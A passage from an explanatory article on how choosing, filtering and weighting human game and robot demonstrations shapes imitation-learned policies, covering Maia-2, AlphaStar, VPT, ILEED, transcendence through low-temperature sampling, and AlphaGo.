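| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

To check whether the new layers had simply learned the answers for the low settings, the researchers trained another set using only the highest setting. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the information needed for a good move was evidently present at every setting. But a layer trained on one feature usually did worse than the original on positions with other features, so the retraining did not produce a better player in general.

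The result covers only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at some rating setting. The 172 features are all visible in the current position, so the network may still lose information about longer plans at low settings. The results also don't show that the output layer causes Maia-2's weaker play at low settings, because the rating enters the network before that layer.

The results suggest that including weak players' games need not harm what a network learns about chess, provided that it also receives the players' ratings. It can learn to recognise threats from everyone's games and use the ratings to predict who will respond to them. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained only on weak players' games, like the lowest of the original Maias, would recognise as many threats. The results also suggest caution in using a network like Maia-2 to study beginners, because it can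 reproduce a beginner's mistake while representing a threat that the beginner may never have seen.

### A position's value depends on who will play it out

The choice of players also changes the value function, because the value of a position is the average result of the people who reached it. Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player then finds five accurate moves and loses otherwise, while a quiet alternative is worth 0.5 to everyone. If strong players find each move 95% of the time and weak players 70% of the time, the sacrifice is worth 0.95⁵ = 0.77 to strong players and 0.70⁵ = 0.17 to weak ones.

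| Games used for training | Learned value of the sacrifice | Move with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong players only | 0.77 | Sacrifice |
| Weak players only | 0.17 | Quiet move |
| Mixed, with half the sacrifices by strong players | 0.47 | Quiet move |
| Mixed, with four-fifths of the sacrifices by strong players | 0.65 | Sacrifice |

Without ratings, a mixed collection gives a value that is wrong for both groups. The last row is the most misleading for a weak player. Strong players are more likely to choose the sacrifice, so its results mostly reflect their skill and make it look good. More games with the same mix would only bring the network's estimate closer to 0.65. If the network receives the ratings, it can learn separate values of 0.77 for strong players and 0.17 for weak ones.

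Narayanan and colleagues trained such a network and used it to decide when a program should replace a human's move. For a move a in position s, they calculated the gain as

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where both terms assume that the human will play the rest of the game. If the program may step in only once, the move with the largest gain is the best choice by definition, provided the network's estimates are right.

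Such moves lost their advantage over Stockfish's when the program chose too many of the moves in a game. In simulated games by 800-rated players, the network's moves did better than Stockfish's as long as the program chose no more than about half of the moves. For 2400-rated players, the limit was about 5%. The more moves the program makes, the less the rest of the game resembles the play of the person whose results the network learned from. Beyond these limits, Stockfish's assumption of perfect play is the better approximation.

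Their trial tested the values on 20 human players. In typical positions, the difference between the two kinds of advice is so small that detecting it could take tens of thousands of games. The researchers therefore selected 100 positions, 20 at each of five rating levels, where by the network's estimate its own move was at least 20 percentage points better than Stockfish's. Each participant played 30 games from positions near their own level. The first move was made for them, using the original player's move in ten games, Stockfish's in ten, and the network's in ten. They played on against the network, which imitated a player of the position's rating.

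The network's moves beat Stockfish's by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level but did no better at the highest. The network had predicted a similar gap at every level, so it apparently overestimated how well weak players would follow up Stockfish's moves and underestimated how well strong players would. Selecting positions with unusually large predicted gaps also tends to select the network's errors, which could explain why there was no gap at the highest level, but not why the gap at the lowest level was larger than predicted. The trial supports the idea that the best move depends on who plays on from it, but it also shows that a network's value estimates for a group of players can be quite inaccurate for real members of that group.

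Narayanan and colleagues also found that a vulnerable enemy king was strongly associated with useful interventions for weak players but not for strong ones. They suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players already know how to deliver checkmate. A vulnerable enemy king may therefore be worth less to a weak player, and an evaluation function fitted to weak players' results could give it a lower weight.

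### Learning from a single player

The narrowest choice is to learn from one person's games. The first method for doing this in chess took a Maia network trained on many players and continued training it on one player's games. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less*, this improved predictions only for players with about 5,000 games. With 1,000 games, the retrained network made worse predictions than the original. Playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

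*Learning to Imitate with Less* introduces Maia4All, which needs only about 20 games. It starts from Maia-2 and first learns how individuals differ, using *prototypes*, who are very active players from all 11 rating categories.

1. Give each prototype player their own embedding in place of the one for their rating category. Train the embeddings and the whole network on the prototypes' games.
2. Train a second network to identify which prototype made a given set of moves.
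3. Show the second network a new player's games. Average the embeddings of the prototypes it finds most similar, giving the closest matches more weight.
4. Adjust this average to predict the new player's moves better, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The test used ten new players from each rating category and 2,048 later positions from each player.

| Method | Accuracy with about 20 games | Accuracy with about 500 games |
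|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, set to the player's rating | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 with an embedding adjusted to the player | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.65% |

The first 20 games brought four-fifths of the improvement that 500 games did. So few games can help this much because they only set a single list of numbers, which places the player among people the network has already learned to model. Adjusting the whole network to 20 games lowered the accuracy to 52.97%, probably because it overfit. With 500 games, adjusting the whole network helped slightly.

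Predictions got worse when all the prototypes came from the same part of the rating range, so even a model of one person benefits from a varied collection of other people's games.

The paper describes Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than the earlier method, but the two started from different networks, so not all of the difference comes from the prototypes. The gain of 1.8 percentage points also looks small given that the second network could pick out the right player from 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time, using about 20 games. Players evidently have recognisable habits, but these habits change the most likely move in only a few positions.

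Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried a simpler method on 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They started each player's embedding from Maia-2's embedding for ratings of 2000 and above, then adjusted it without prototypes. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, similar to the half-point gain in the table from adjusting Maia-2 directly. Maia-2 had also learned from online games, and its top category covers everyone from strong amateurs to world champions.

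The researchers argue that move-matching is a poor measure of style because it penalises a player's natural variation. They instead compared the distributions of the changes that moves make to the board, on a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical. The distance was at most 0.069 between different games by the same player and at least 0.101 between games by different players.

By this measure, adjusting the embedding reduced the average distance between the model and its player from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a short search reduced it to 0.101, although the model then chose the player's actual move only 26.3% of the time. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may smooth the distribution rather than bring it closer to the player's style. Even if the drop to 0.101 does reflect style, the model was still no closer to its player than the two most similar players in the study were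 to each other.

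## Filtering and weighting games and moves

After choosing the players, a programmer must decide which of their games and moves to use, and how much each should count. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded move the same weight. Deleting a move sets its weight to zero, and including it twice doubles the weight. Filters therefore change the policy by changing how often the program sees each kind of move.

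### Duplicates, openings and the clock

Games repeat each other mostly in the opening, so removing duplicates mainly removes opening positions. Suppose a collection has 1,000 games of 80 positions each, and the first ten positions of every game come from a pool of 500. Removing duplicates reduces the opening's share of positions from 12.5% to 0.7%.

Hoki and Kaneko excluded handicap games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, from Bonanza's training data. They also removed duplicates, which left about 102 moves per game in a set of 1,000 games but only 94 in the main set of 47,566, presumably because a larger collection repeats more openings. Removing duplicates suited Bonanza's evaluation function but would harm a cloned policy, because cloning depends on move frequencies.

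Dropping the opening makes sense for a test but not for training, because a policy trained without it would start every game in positions it had never seen. Monroe and colleagues left the easily memorised first ten moves of each game out of Maia-3's test but kept them in the training data. Hoki and Kaneko also filtered their test, leaving out positions with only one legal move or an easy checkmate.

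Monroe and colleagues applied the test's 30-second limit to the training data, to remove moves made under time pressure. These moves are noisy, but they also come late in the game, so the filter probably removes more endgame moves than opening moves. The resulting policy imitates people who still have time to think, which may make it too careful as a practice opponent in the last seconds of a blitz game. An alternative is to keep the moves and give the network the clock as an input, as *Otter* does.

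Maia-3's training also uses at most 32 random positions from each game. Without this limit, a game as long as Metge's against Nagy, with 138 moves in all, would count more than four times as much as one with 32.

### Keeping only the winners

Keeping only the winner's moves to improve the data can favour the worse move. Suppose 100 strong players all open with A and win 60% of their games, but would win 65% with B. Another 100 players are weak, and all open with B and win 40%, but would win 35% with A. B is five percentage points better for both groups, but if they play equally many games, 60% of the winners' openings are A.

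If each player plays one game, the strong players win 60 and the weak players win 40. A's share is 50% of all the games but 60% of the winners' games, because filtering for winners selects strong players, who tend to play A. A policy cloned from the winners therefore plays A more often than one cloned from everybody, although A is the worse opening.

In general, for any move a in a position,

share of a among winners = share of a among all players × (win rate after a) / (overall win rate).

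For A this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6. The formula uses the win rate of the people who chose the move, so it does not separate the quality of the move from the skill of the players.

Comparing players of the same strength removes the false preference for A, because A's share is 100% among the strong players and zero among the weak players, both before and after the filter. But the games still can't show that B is better, because no strong player tried B and no weak player tried A. Showing that requires some players in each group to choose the other group's opening, and the table assumes that 20 in each group do.

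| Players | Opening | Games | Wins | Share of the group's games | Share of the group's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A | 80 | 48 | 80% | 79% |
| Strong | B | 20 | 13 | 20% | 21% |
| Weak | A | 20 | 7 | 20% | 18% |
| Weak | B | 80 | 32 | 80% | 82% |
| All | A | 100 | 55 | 50% | 55% |
| All | B | 100 | 45 | 50% | 45% |

Within each group, the filter now correctly favours B, but in the combined data it still favours A. A programmer can avoid the error by filtering within narrow rating bands or by giving the network the rating as an input. The opponent's rating matters as well. Nagy's expected score against Metge was 0.97, so a win in that game would have been very weak evidence of the quality of his moves.

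The table also shows that the filter is weak. Even with the error removed, B's share among the strong players rises by only about one percentage point. Most chess moves change the chance of winning by less than five percentage points, so keeping only the winners would change the policy even less.

The filter has other drawbacks. It keeps the winner's blunders, so if Nagy had won, 24...Rbc8 would have stayed in the data. It discards drawn games, including Metge's, although a draw was an excellent result for him. It also removes the moves of players who fell behind and lost, so the policy is trained on fewer examples of how to defend a bad position.

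A softer version keeps all the games, gives the network each game's result as an input, and sets that input to a win when the program plays. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of method on StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and see only part of the map. The method did no better than plain behaviour cloning.

### Strong winners in StarCraft

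The best-known use of a winners' filter is in AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program DeepMind presented in 2019. DeepMind first trained a policy on 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. It then continued training the policy on only the winners' side of about 16,000 games by players rated above 6,200. In games where both sides played the Protoss race, the policy's win rate against a strong built-in opponent rose from 87% to 96%.

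Combining the two filters reduced the bias in the example above, because everyone above 6,200 is very strong. But since the two were applied together, the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

The fine-tuned policy was weaker than the players it had copied. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the policy averaged a rating of 3,699 against people online, above 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the minimum player rating for the fine-tuning games. Compounding errors are a likely reason, since a game requires more than a thousand actions. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level only after further training by reinforcement learning.

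Mathieu and colleagues later rebuilt the imitation stage with a different selection of games. They started with nearly 5 million and kept the threshold of 3,500, which left about 1.4 million. They trained on both sides of each game, including the losers' moves. Instead of applying the second filter, they gave the network each player's rating as an input, so it could still learn from games the filter would have removed. They set this input to the highest value when the program played.

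Mathieu and colleagues report a 90% win rate against the earlier cloned agent. They had also improved the network, and their best agents used a value function as well as cloning, so the result doesn't show how much the new selection helped.

The StarCraft data needed one more filter, which turn-based games don't need. A StarCraft game has about 15,000 time steps, and a player acts in only about one in twelve of them, so a policy that always did nothing would match the player about 92% of the time. Mathieu and colleagues therefore kept only the steps with an action and had the policy also predict the waiting time until the next action.

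### Fine-tuning on a chosen part of the game

Fine-tuning can also concentrate on one kind of situation. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI did this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools and buildings. They collected 270,000 hours of online video and kept about 70,000, removing footage with logos or the player's face on screen and footage from other devices or game modes. They filtered mainly to save computation, because they expected a large enough model to cope with the unfiltered videos.

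The videos did not record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, trained a network on these recordings to infer actions from video, and used it to label the other videos. A policy cloned from the 70,000 hours of labeled video could chop down trees, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables (the workbenches that players need for most tools) per hour of play, while the paid players averaged 5.44.

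The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on two smaller sets. The table compares the results with the original policy.

| | Early-game videos | House-building games |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Content | First five minutes of videos about starting a new world | Paid players building a basic house in about ten minutes |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
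| Wooden planks made | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| New behaviour | None | Making wooden and stone tools |

The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so this fine-tuning only gave them more weight. It made existing skills more frequent without adding new ones. The house-building games were new data with recorded actions, and many of the players began by making tools. Because the two sets differ in more than their subject, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

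The factor of 213 also doesn't measure skill. Multiplying it by 0.19 gives about 40 crafting tables an hour, over seven times as many as the paid players made in ordinary play. The policy had learned to act as people do at the start of a building task, and it kept doing so for an hour.

The best filter can depend on what the policy will be used for. Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to teach the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long chain of earlier steps. In preliminary tests, starting from the early-game policy worked better than starting from the house-building one, even though the house-building set had produced the larger immediate change. The early-game policy eventually made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Without either kind of fine-tuning, the policy got stuck before it could smelt iron.

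### Weighting players by their estimated skill

Deleting a weak player's games also deletes their good moves. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) keep all the games and estimate how far to trust each player. Their method, ILEED, requires labels for who played each game, but not for how strong each player is.

ILEED describes each situation s by a short list of numbers f(s), which states how much each of several skills matters there. A second list, ωᵢ, states how good player i is at each skill. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives f(s)·ωᵢ, which an S-shaped curve turns into a skill level between 0 and 1:

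ρ = σ(f(s)·ωᵢ).

The model then assumes that the player follows a good policy π with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of the K available actions at random:

probability of action a = ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/K.

The program adjusts f, ω and π together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If ρ is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

In effect, this weights each move by the probability that it came from π rather than a random choice. The table shows this weight in a position with 30 legal moves.

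| How likely π makes the move | Weight if the player's ρ is 0.99 | Weight if the player's ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.23 |

A common move counts almost as much from a weak player as from a strong one, but a surprising move counts fully only if the player is usually reliable.

ILEED can estimate skill without ratings because good players tend to agree with each other, while random mistakes differ from player to player. But human mistakes in chess are often not random. If most players fall for the same trap, the model treats the mistake as good play. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of mistakes is simple and suggest trying others.

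"Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" tests its method, ILEED, on chess endgames with only kings and pawns, taken from Lichess games by players rated between 1000 and 2000. It divides the players by rating into five groups of equal size and treats each group as one demonstrator. The estimated skill rose with the ratings, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups were almost equal.

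The policies played badly. ILEED's policy lost an average of 3.27 pawns per move by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for behaviour cloning and 12.30 for random moves. These averages count a forced checkmate as 100 pawns, so a few very bad moves account for much of the loss. The test supports ILEED as a way to rank groups of players, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would improve a competent chess program.

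The chess test also used a single skill level for each group. Letting skill vary with the situation mattered only in a simulated test, in which a player had to unlock a door, cross a gap in a strip of lava and walk to a goal. Each of three demonstrators was good at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. Behaviour cloning scored 0.10 out of 1, ILEED with one skill level per demonstrator scored 0.19, and the full version scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were good at everything, cloning and ILEED did about equally well, so the weighting did not hurt performance.

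Something similar could help in chess, where one player may be good at attacking and another at endgames, but these results don't show that it would. Where reliable ratings exist, a network can use them instead of estimating skill from the moves.

### Weighting single moves

If a program can estimate how good each move was, it can weight the moves one by one. A common formula multiplies a move's contribution to the cloning objective by

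exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where Q − V is how much better the move is than the player's average choice in that position, and β sets how strict the weighting is. With a β of 0, every move counts equally.

Suppose 24...Rbc8 lowered Nagy's expected score by 0.17 compared with his average choice. The blunder would get a weight of 0.60 with a β of 3 and 0.03 with a β of 20. His other moves in the game would keep their own weights, including the ones he needed to hold the draw afterwards. A filter on whole games would keep or drop all of his moves together.

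Estimating Q and V for the formula requires a reward. *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for robots from how skilled people move. Skilled movement tends to be coordinated, so a few patterns describe most of the joints' motion. SynIL works in three steps.

1. Cut each demonstration into short segments and measure how well a few patterns describe each one. Add a small bonus for variety, because otherwise standing still would get a high score.
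2. Train a network to give each single action a reward, so that the rewards in a segment add up to its score.
3. Learn Q and V from these rewards, and clone the actions with the weights above.

The main test used 300 demonstrations per task from six people of varying skill controlling a simulated robot arm. SynIL's policy moved a can to its target in 94.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% for behaviour cloning. In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, SynIL's policy succeeded in 49.3% of trials and behaviour cloning in 24.0%.

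The method did worse than cloning on one set of demonstrations from a simulated hopping robot. Tanaka and colleagues also warn that a repeated failure can be well coordinated and score highly, while a successful recovery can look messy. They set the size of the variety bonus by comparing the scores with the true reward, so the method partly relied on that reward.

### Testing automatic quality scores

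Many other methods score whole demonstrations and drop the worst. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared seven such scores on one simulated task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi deliberately damaged 40% of the demonstrations and computed the scores without information about which ones were damaged. For each score, Bedi then trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations that remained after filtering.

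In the main experiment, the damaged demonstrations contained one serious mistake, in which the robot opened its gripper while carrying the object and dropped it. The table shows how often each score ranked a clean demonstration above a damaged one (guessing gives 50%) and how often the resulting policy succeeded.

| Score used to select demonstrations | Based on | Clean ranked above damaged | Policy's success rate |
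|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 36.0% |
| Smoothness of movement | Actions | 24% | 27.3% |
| Detection of unusual action statistics | Actions | 54% | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the whole data set | States | 76% | 37.3% |
| Similarity to the nearest demonstrations | States and actions | 86% | 48.0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the damage | Hidden labels | 100% | 62.7% |

None of the scores based only on actions helped. The smoothness score ranked the damaged demonstrations higher, and the policy trained with it had the lowest success rate, although the difference from using no filter could be chance. The score based on agreement with the whole data set detected much of the damage but hardly improved the policy, possibly because the damaged demonstrations had shifted the average it used for comparison.

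The results were different when the damage was a slight tremor, noise, a detour or an early stop. In those cases, detecting unusual action statistics raised the success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% from perfect filtering, though these rates varied widely between runs. Bedi's explanation is that small random errors average out over many demonstrations, while a wrong action that always occurs at the same stage does not.

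Bedi chose the types of damage partly to separate the two kinds of score, and this choice partly explains why the action-based scores failed. The experiment also covers only one simple task, with three training runs per condition. It shows that a quality score can fail badly, but not how often this happens with real demonstrations.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) scores each demonstration simply by how much the path of the robot's hand wavers. Frequent corrections and jerks give a path high *spectral power*, a measure of the strength of its oscillations. The researchers dropped the half of the demonstrations with the highest spectral power, and the average success rate over eight experiments rose from 58% to 74%.

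The filter helped most with demonstrations by 15 people who had little experience of controlling a robot, raising the success rate in one task from 31% to 86%. It made little difference with demonstrations by more skilled people, and in one experiment it slightly lowered the success rate. On the inexperienced people's data, the filter often did better than selecting demonstrations by human quality labels, so the demonstrations that people rate highest are not always the most useful for training.

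Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults to show a real robot how to open a microwave, and used their demonstrations to fine-tune a large pretrained model. Dropping 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the results for individual participants are uncertain, but the success rate rose for all five.

This score ignores whether the task succeeded, so it would probably fail to flag a smooth movement that drops the object. The two studies are compatible if Sojib and colleagues' participants mostly made shaky movements, while Bedi's simulated robot made smooth mistakes. So a programmer needs to know what is wrong with the data before choosing a score.

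### How far the robot results apply to games

The evidence on automatic quality scores comes from robots, and the scores mostly don't transfer to board games because a chess move has no smoothness or tremor to measure. Mouse movements in a video game can be measured this way, but a player with a shaky hand may still carry out a good plan.

Bedi's distinction between actions and their consequences does apply. As an action, 24...Rbc8 is an ordinary rook move, and the mistake shows only in the position it leads to. Chess programmers have a far better tool for finding such mistakes than the robot researchers had, because Stockfish can assess the position before and after every move. A program can then reduce the weight of the blunder and keep the moves that follow, which show how people recover.

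Whether to remove blunders depends on the purpose of the learned player. Removing them makes sense for a strong player, but it would spoil a practice opponent that is supposed to make human mistakes. Robot studies work with a few hundred demonstrations, while chess collections hold millions of games. Random errors should matter less in such large collections, but adding more games will not remove a mistake that most players make in the same position.

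Bedi recommends judging a filter by the policy it produces. This is easier in games than in robotics, because a programmer can train one player on the filtered games and another on the same number of unfiltered ones, then have them play each other. Hoki and Kaneko ran this kind of test when they matched versions of Bonanza trained on games from different rating bands.

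## How a learned player can exceed the players it learned from

Filtering and weighting the data bring a copied policy closer to the best players in it, but some learned players surpass them all. T-REX outperformed its demonstrators using a reward learned from games ranked by quality, and some engines have used evaluation functions learned from experts while searching deeper than any expert could. A policy that only copies moves can also outplay everyone it copied if those players make different mistakes.

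### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say a model transcends the players in its training data when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They prove that a model that copies those players exactly can't do this.

Suppose three players face the same position, which has four legal moves. They find the best move 30%, 40% and 60% of the time. If each player supplies a third of the data, a perfectly cloned policy finds it (30 + 40 + 60)/3 = 43% of the time, which is worse than the best player. In general, if k players contribute equally in every position, then

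reward of the copy = average reward of the k players ≤ reward of the best player.

More games would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The copy can do better if it doesn't sample from these probabilities as they stand. A *sampling temperature* t changes the probability p of each move to

p^(1/t) / Σ p^(1/t),

where the sum runs over all legal moves. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature close to 0 makes the model choose its likeliest move almost every time.

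Whether a low temperature helps depends on whether the players make the same mistakes. In the example, wrong moves make up 57% of the total. If these are spread evenly over the other three moves, each gets 19%, and the best move leads with 43%. If all three players make the same mistake, that wrong move leads with 57%.

| Temperature | Best move chosen if the mistakes spread evenly | Best move chosen if everyone makes the same mistake |
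|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 25% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players. When their mistakes are spread evenly, the model overtakes the best player at a temperature of 0.5 and is always right near 0. But when the players share a mistake that they make 57% of the time, the model makes it every time at a low temperature. The vote picks the best move here unless more than about 76% of the mistakes are the same wrong move.

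Zhang and colleagues prove that the method also works in two simpler cases. In the first, a single player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, and a low temperature removes the random moves. In the second, each player plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. The random moves are spread across the available options, so the best move gets the most votes in every kind of position.

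### The chess experiment

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from 2023. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. The networks read the games as text, one character at a time. They were not given a board, the players' ratings or the rules of chess. When playing, a network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

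Each network played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against the Maia networks on Lichess.

The first two networks exceeded the best players they had learned from only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached ratings of about 1500, which put the first nearly 500 points above the best player it had learned from. The third network learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

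The researchers then examined 100 games that the first network played at the low temperature. They used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare each of the network's moves with 100 moves sampled from the same position at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

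Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, some of which improved by more than five points. In one example, White had pinned a black rook to the queen, and every move but one lost a lot of material. Lowering the temperature shifted the probability to the move that avoided this. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one large mistake, and they may not all make the same mistake.

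Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its players' moves were less varied. They measured variety by normalised entropy:

− Σ p log₂ p / log₂(number of legal moves).

The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. In the four-move example, it is 0.94 when the mistakes are spread evenly and 0.49 when everyone who makes a mistake makes the same one. Average entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500, which is what we would expect if the explanation is correct.

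This evidence is weak because entropy can only be measured well in positions with many recorded moves. The researchers sampled a million games from each set and used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 positions per set. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurements largely miss the middlegame, where many games are decided. Entropy also rises when players split between two equally good openings, although a vote between them corrects no mistake.

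Another possible explanation is the size of the networks. A network of 50 million parameters that works from text alone may be unable to play much better than 1500, whichever games it learns from. This would also explain why the first two networks stopped at about the same level.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia networks, when run at a low temperature, seem to outplay the people they copy. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems clearly weaker than those players, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, networks trained on professional games have not passed the middle expert ranks on various online servers. Voting among the players' moves seems to remove careless mistakes more easily than it replaces strong players' planning.

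### What each route needs from the data

Averaging is one of three routes that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish.

| Route | How the model exceeds its sources | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | It averages out their mistakes | Many sources whose mistakes differ |
| Selection | It follows different sources in different situations | More examples from each source in the situations that source handles well |
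| Generalisation | It combines knowledge that no single source has | Enough varied examples of how to combine knowledge |

Selecting which moves to train on can make a copy more accurate than the players it learned from, even without lowering the temperature. Suppose Anna finds the best move in 80% of attacking positions and 40% of endgames, while Ben finds it in 40% of attacking positions and 80% of endgames. If the test positions are half attacking positions and half endgames, each player is right 60% of the time. A copy trained on equal numbers of moves from each player in each kind of position is also right 60% of the time. But if Anna supplies 80% of the attacking moves and Ben supplies 80% of the endgame moves, the copy is right 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of the time.

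For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection requires

average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0,

where r_a is the reward a earns in a situation and g_a is the share of the examples there that come from a. In other words, the better source in a situation must tend to supply more of the examples. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both kinds of position. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Anna were better at everything, the average could still be positive, but mixing in Ben's moves could only make the copy worse than Anna. Chess players may create the right mixture themselves, since they tend to choose openings that lead to positions they understand.

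The researchers tested the three routes with language models, using invented facts that the models could not already know. Each simulated writer had some correct and some false beliefs, and a model learned from the texts the writers produced.

In the denoising experiment, each writer was right about only 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 writers answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about as many as a single writer at a temperature of 1. In the selection experiment, each writer knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet the model was almost always right when there were enough writers and they mostly kept to the subjects they knew.

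Generalisation was much harder. A typical question required combining two facts known to different writers, such as the country where a person was born and that country's capital. The model had seen 80,000 examples of combining two facts from a single writer's subject. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it was allowed to write down the intermediate fact, but this split each question into two easier ones, each of which some writer could answer, so the task became one of selection rather than generalisation.

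These models learned facts rather than moves, so the results are only a rough guide to what a collection of games must contain. Abreu and colleagues also say their taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills. In board games, programs discover new skills through search and self-play.

### AlphaGo's start from human games

AlphaGo's policy network was trained on human positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Silver and colleagues report that it predicted moves far better than the previous best, which was right 44.4% of the time, and that small improvements in accuracy made the whole program much stronger.

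A copy of this network then improved through self-play:

1. The current network plays a set of games against an earlier version of itself, chosen at random so that it doesn't adapt to a single opponent.
2. The program makes the moves from the games it won more likely and the moves from the games it lost less likely.
3. It repeats these steps, regularly adding the latest version to the pool of opponents.

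Step 2 resembles the winners' filter but avoids the filter's main bias. The same policy plays both the winning and losing moves, so a move doesn't look good merely because stronger players prefer it. The program can also generate as many new games as it needs to detect even a slight advantage of one move over another.

After more than a million games, the new network won over 80% of its games against the human-trained one. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move, while the network did not look ahead. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

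AlphaGo itself also searched. Its *Monte Carlo tree search* explores one line of play at a time and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q is the average result of the lines that began with move a, P is the policy network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c sets how much the policy influences the search.

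Suppose c is 1 and the search has explored 100 lines. It has tried move A 80 times, with a Q of 0.50 and a P of 60%, and move B 4 times, with a Q of 0.45 and a P of 10%. A scores 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57 and B scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. An untried move with a P of 0.1% gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the search may not try it for a long time.

The human-trained policy worked better in this search than the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play policy's games worked better than one trained on the human-trained policy's games. The best version of AlphaGo therefore used the human-trained policy to propose moves and the value network trained on self-play games to judge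 positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero's start from nothing

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It started with random moves and used a single network to predict both the next move and the winner. In self-play, it chose each move with a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games. Each improvement in the network made the next searches stronger.

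After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

The 100–0 result shows that human games are unnecessary in Go. It doesn't show that they are harmful, because the programs also had different networks. In a separate test, a newer type of network improved play by over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These gains could account for much of the difference in strength.

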